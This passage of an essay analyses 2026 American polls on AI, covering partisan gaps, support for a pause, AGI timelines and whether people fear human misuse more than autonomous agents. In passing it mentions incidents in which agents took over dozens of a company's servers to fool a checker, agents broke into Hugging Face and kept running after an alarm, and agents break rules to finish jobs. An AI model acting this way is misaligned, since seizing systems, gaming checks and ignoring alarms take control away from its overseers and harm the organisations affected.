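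Other polls from the autumn also show a partisan gap. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. But in the Fox poll of March, Republicans were more worried than the average voter that AI would take control, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party. YouGov's comparison also covers three years, so it doesn't show whether liberals changed their minds in 2026 or earlier.

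### A slowdown, a catastrophe and a date

People can want AI development to slow down, fear a catastrophe or expect AGI soon without holding the other two opinions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. That is a good reason to want slower development, even if AGI never arrives and AI poses no danger to humanity. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, expected AI to keep progressing fast and said the speed didn't really bother her.

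In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and 48% wanted a pause. So at least 15% saw that risk but did not support a pause. The true share is probably higher, because some supporters of a pause must have been thinking about jobs or schools instead. People in this group may think that a pause would fail, or that China would carry on.

Very few pollsters ask the public when it expects AGI, and the published accounts of the five autumn polls report no expected date. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, is one of the few polls with a section on timelines. Its interviews ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents. So there is no good evidence on whether the incidents made the public expect AGI sooner.

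People's other answers also don't show when they expect AGI. Menon and Zhang found in an experiment that telling people an earlier date barely affected the policies they supported, so a demand for a slowdown is little evidence of an earlier expected date. The incidents could move the expected date either way. A reader who learns that agents took over dozens of a company's servers in a few days may decide that AI is more advanced than they thought. Another may notice that the agents did it to fool a checker that wasn't there, and decide that AI is still not very intelligent.

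### Fear of people and fear of agents

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. These results don't show that most people still think of AI as a tool or that they don't understand what an agent is.

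The answers don't justify that conclusion. Respondents had to choose between misuse and agents acting on their own, so someone who fears both but finds misuse slightly worse counts the same as someone who thinks an agent could never do anything by itself. When CBS News asked about each danger separately, most Americans worried about both. Misuse is also more familiar. People have seen faked videos and heard of relatives who lost money to scammers, but very few have seen an agent ignore its instructions. Someone who understands agents well could reasonably think that criminals using them will do more damage than agents acting on their own.

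Other answers suggest that people do care whether a human makes the decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found Americans more open to AI that assists with some high-stakes decisions than to AI that makes those decisions alone. They hold this view even as personal use of AI has grown from 45% in late 2024 to 68% now. The finding that eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control also suggests this, although "human control" might mean anything from an approval button to a law.

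Quinnipiac's two answers also overlap when agents are involved. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and an agent did most of the work. Someone who fears a repeat would probably answer "humans", even though the fear is about agents. Plain errors fit neither answer well. If an agent deletes a hospital's records because it misread a folder name, nobody has used AI to do harm, and "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" sounds much more sinister than a mistake. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify, since a respondent could blame the agents for attacking or OpenAI for letting them run after an alarm.

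Pollsters could learn more by describing specific cases. They could ask how worried people are that a criminal will use an agent to rob them, that an agent will make an expensive mistake with their money, and that an agent will break a rule to finish a job they gave it. Respondents wouldn't need to know the word "agent" to answer, and the results would show which dangers they had thought about.
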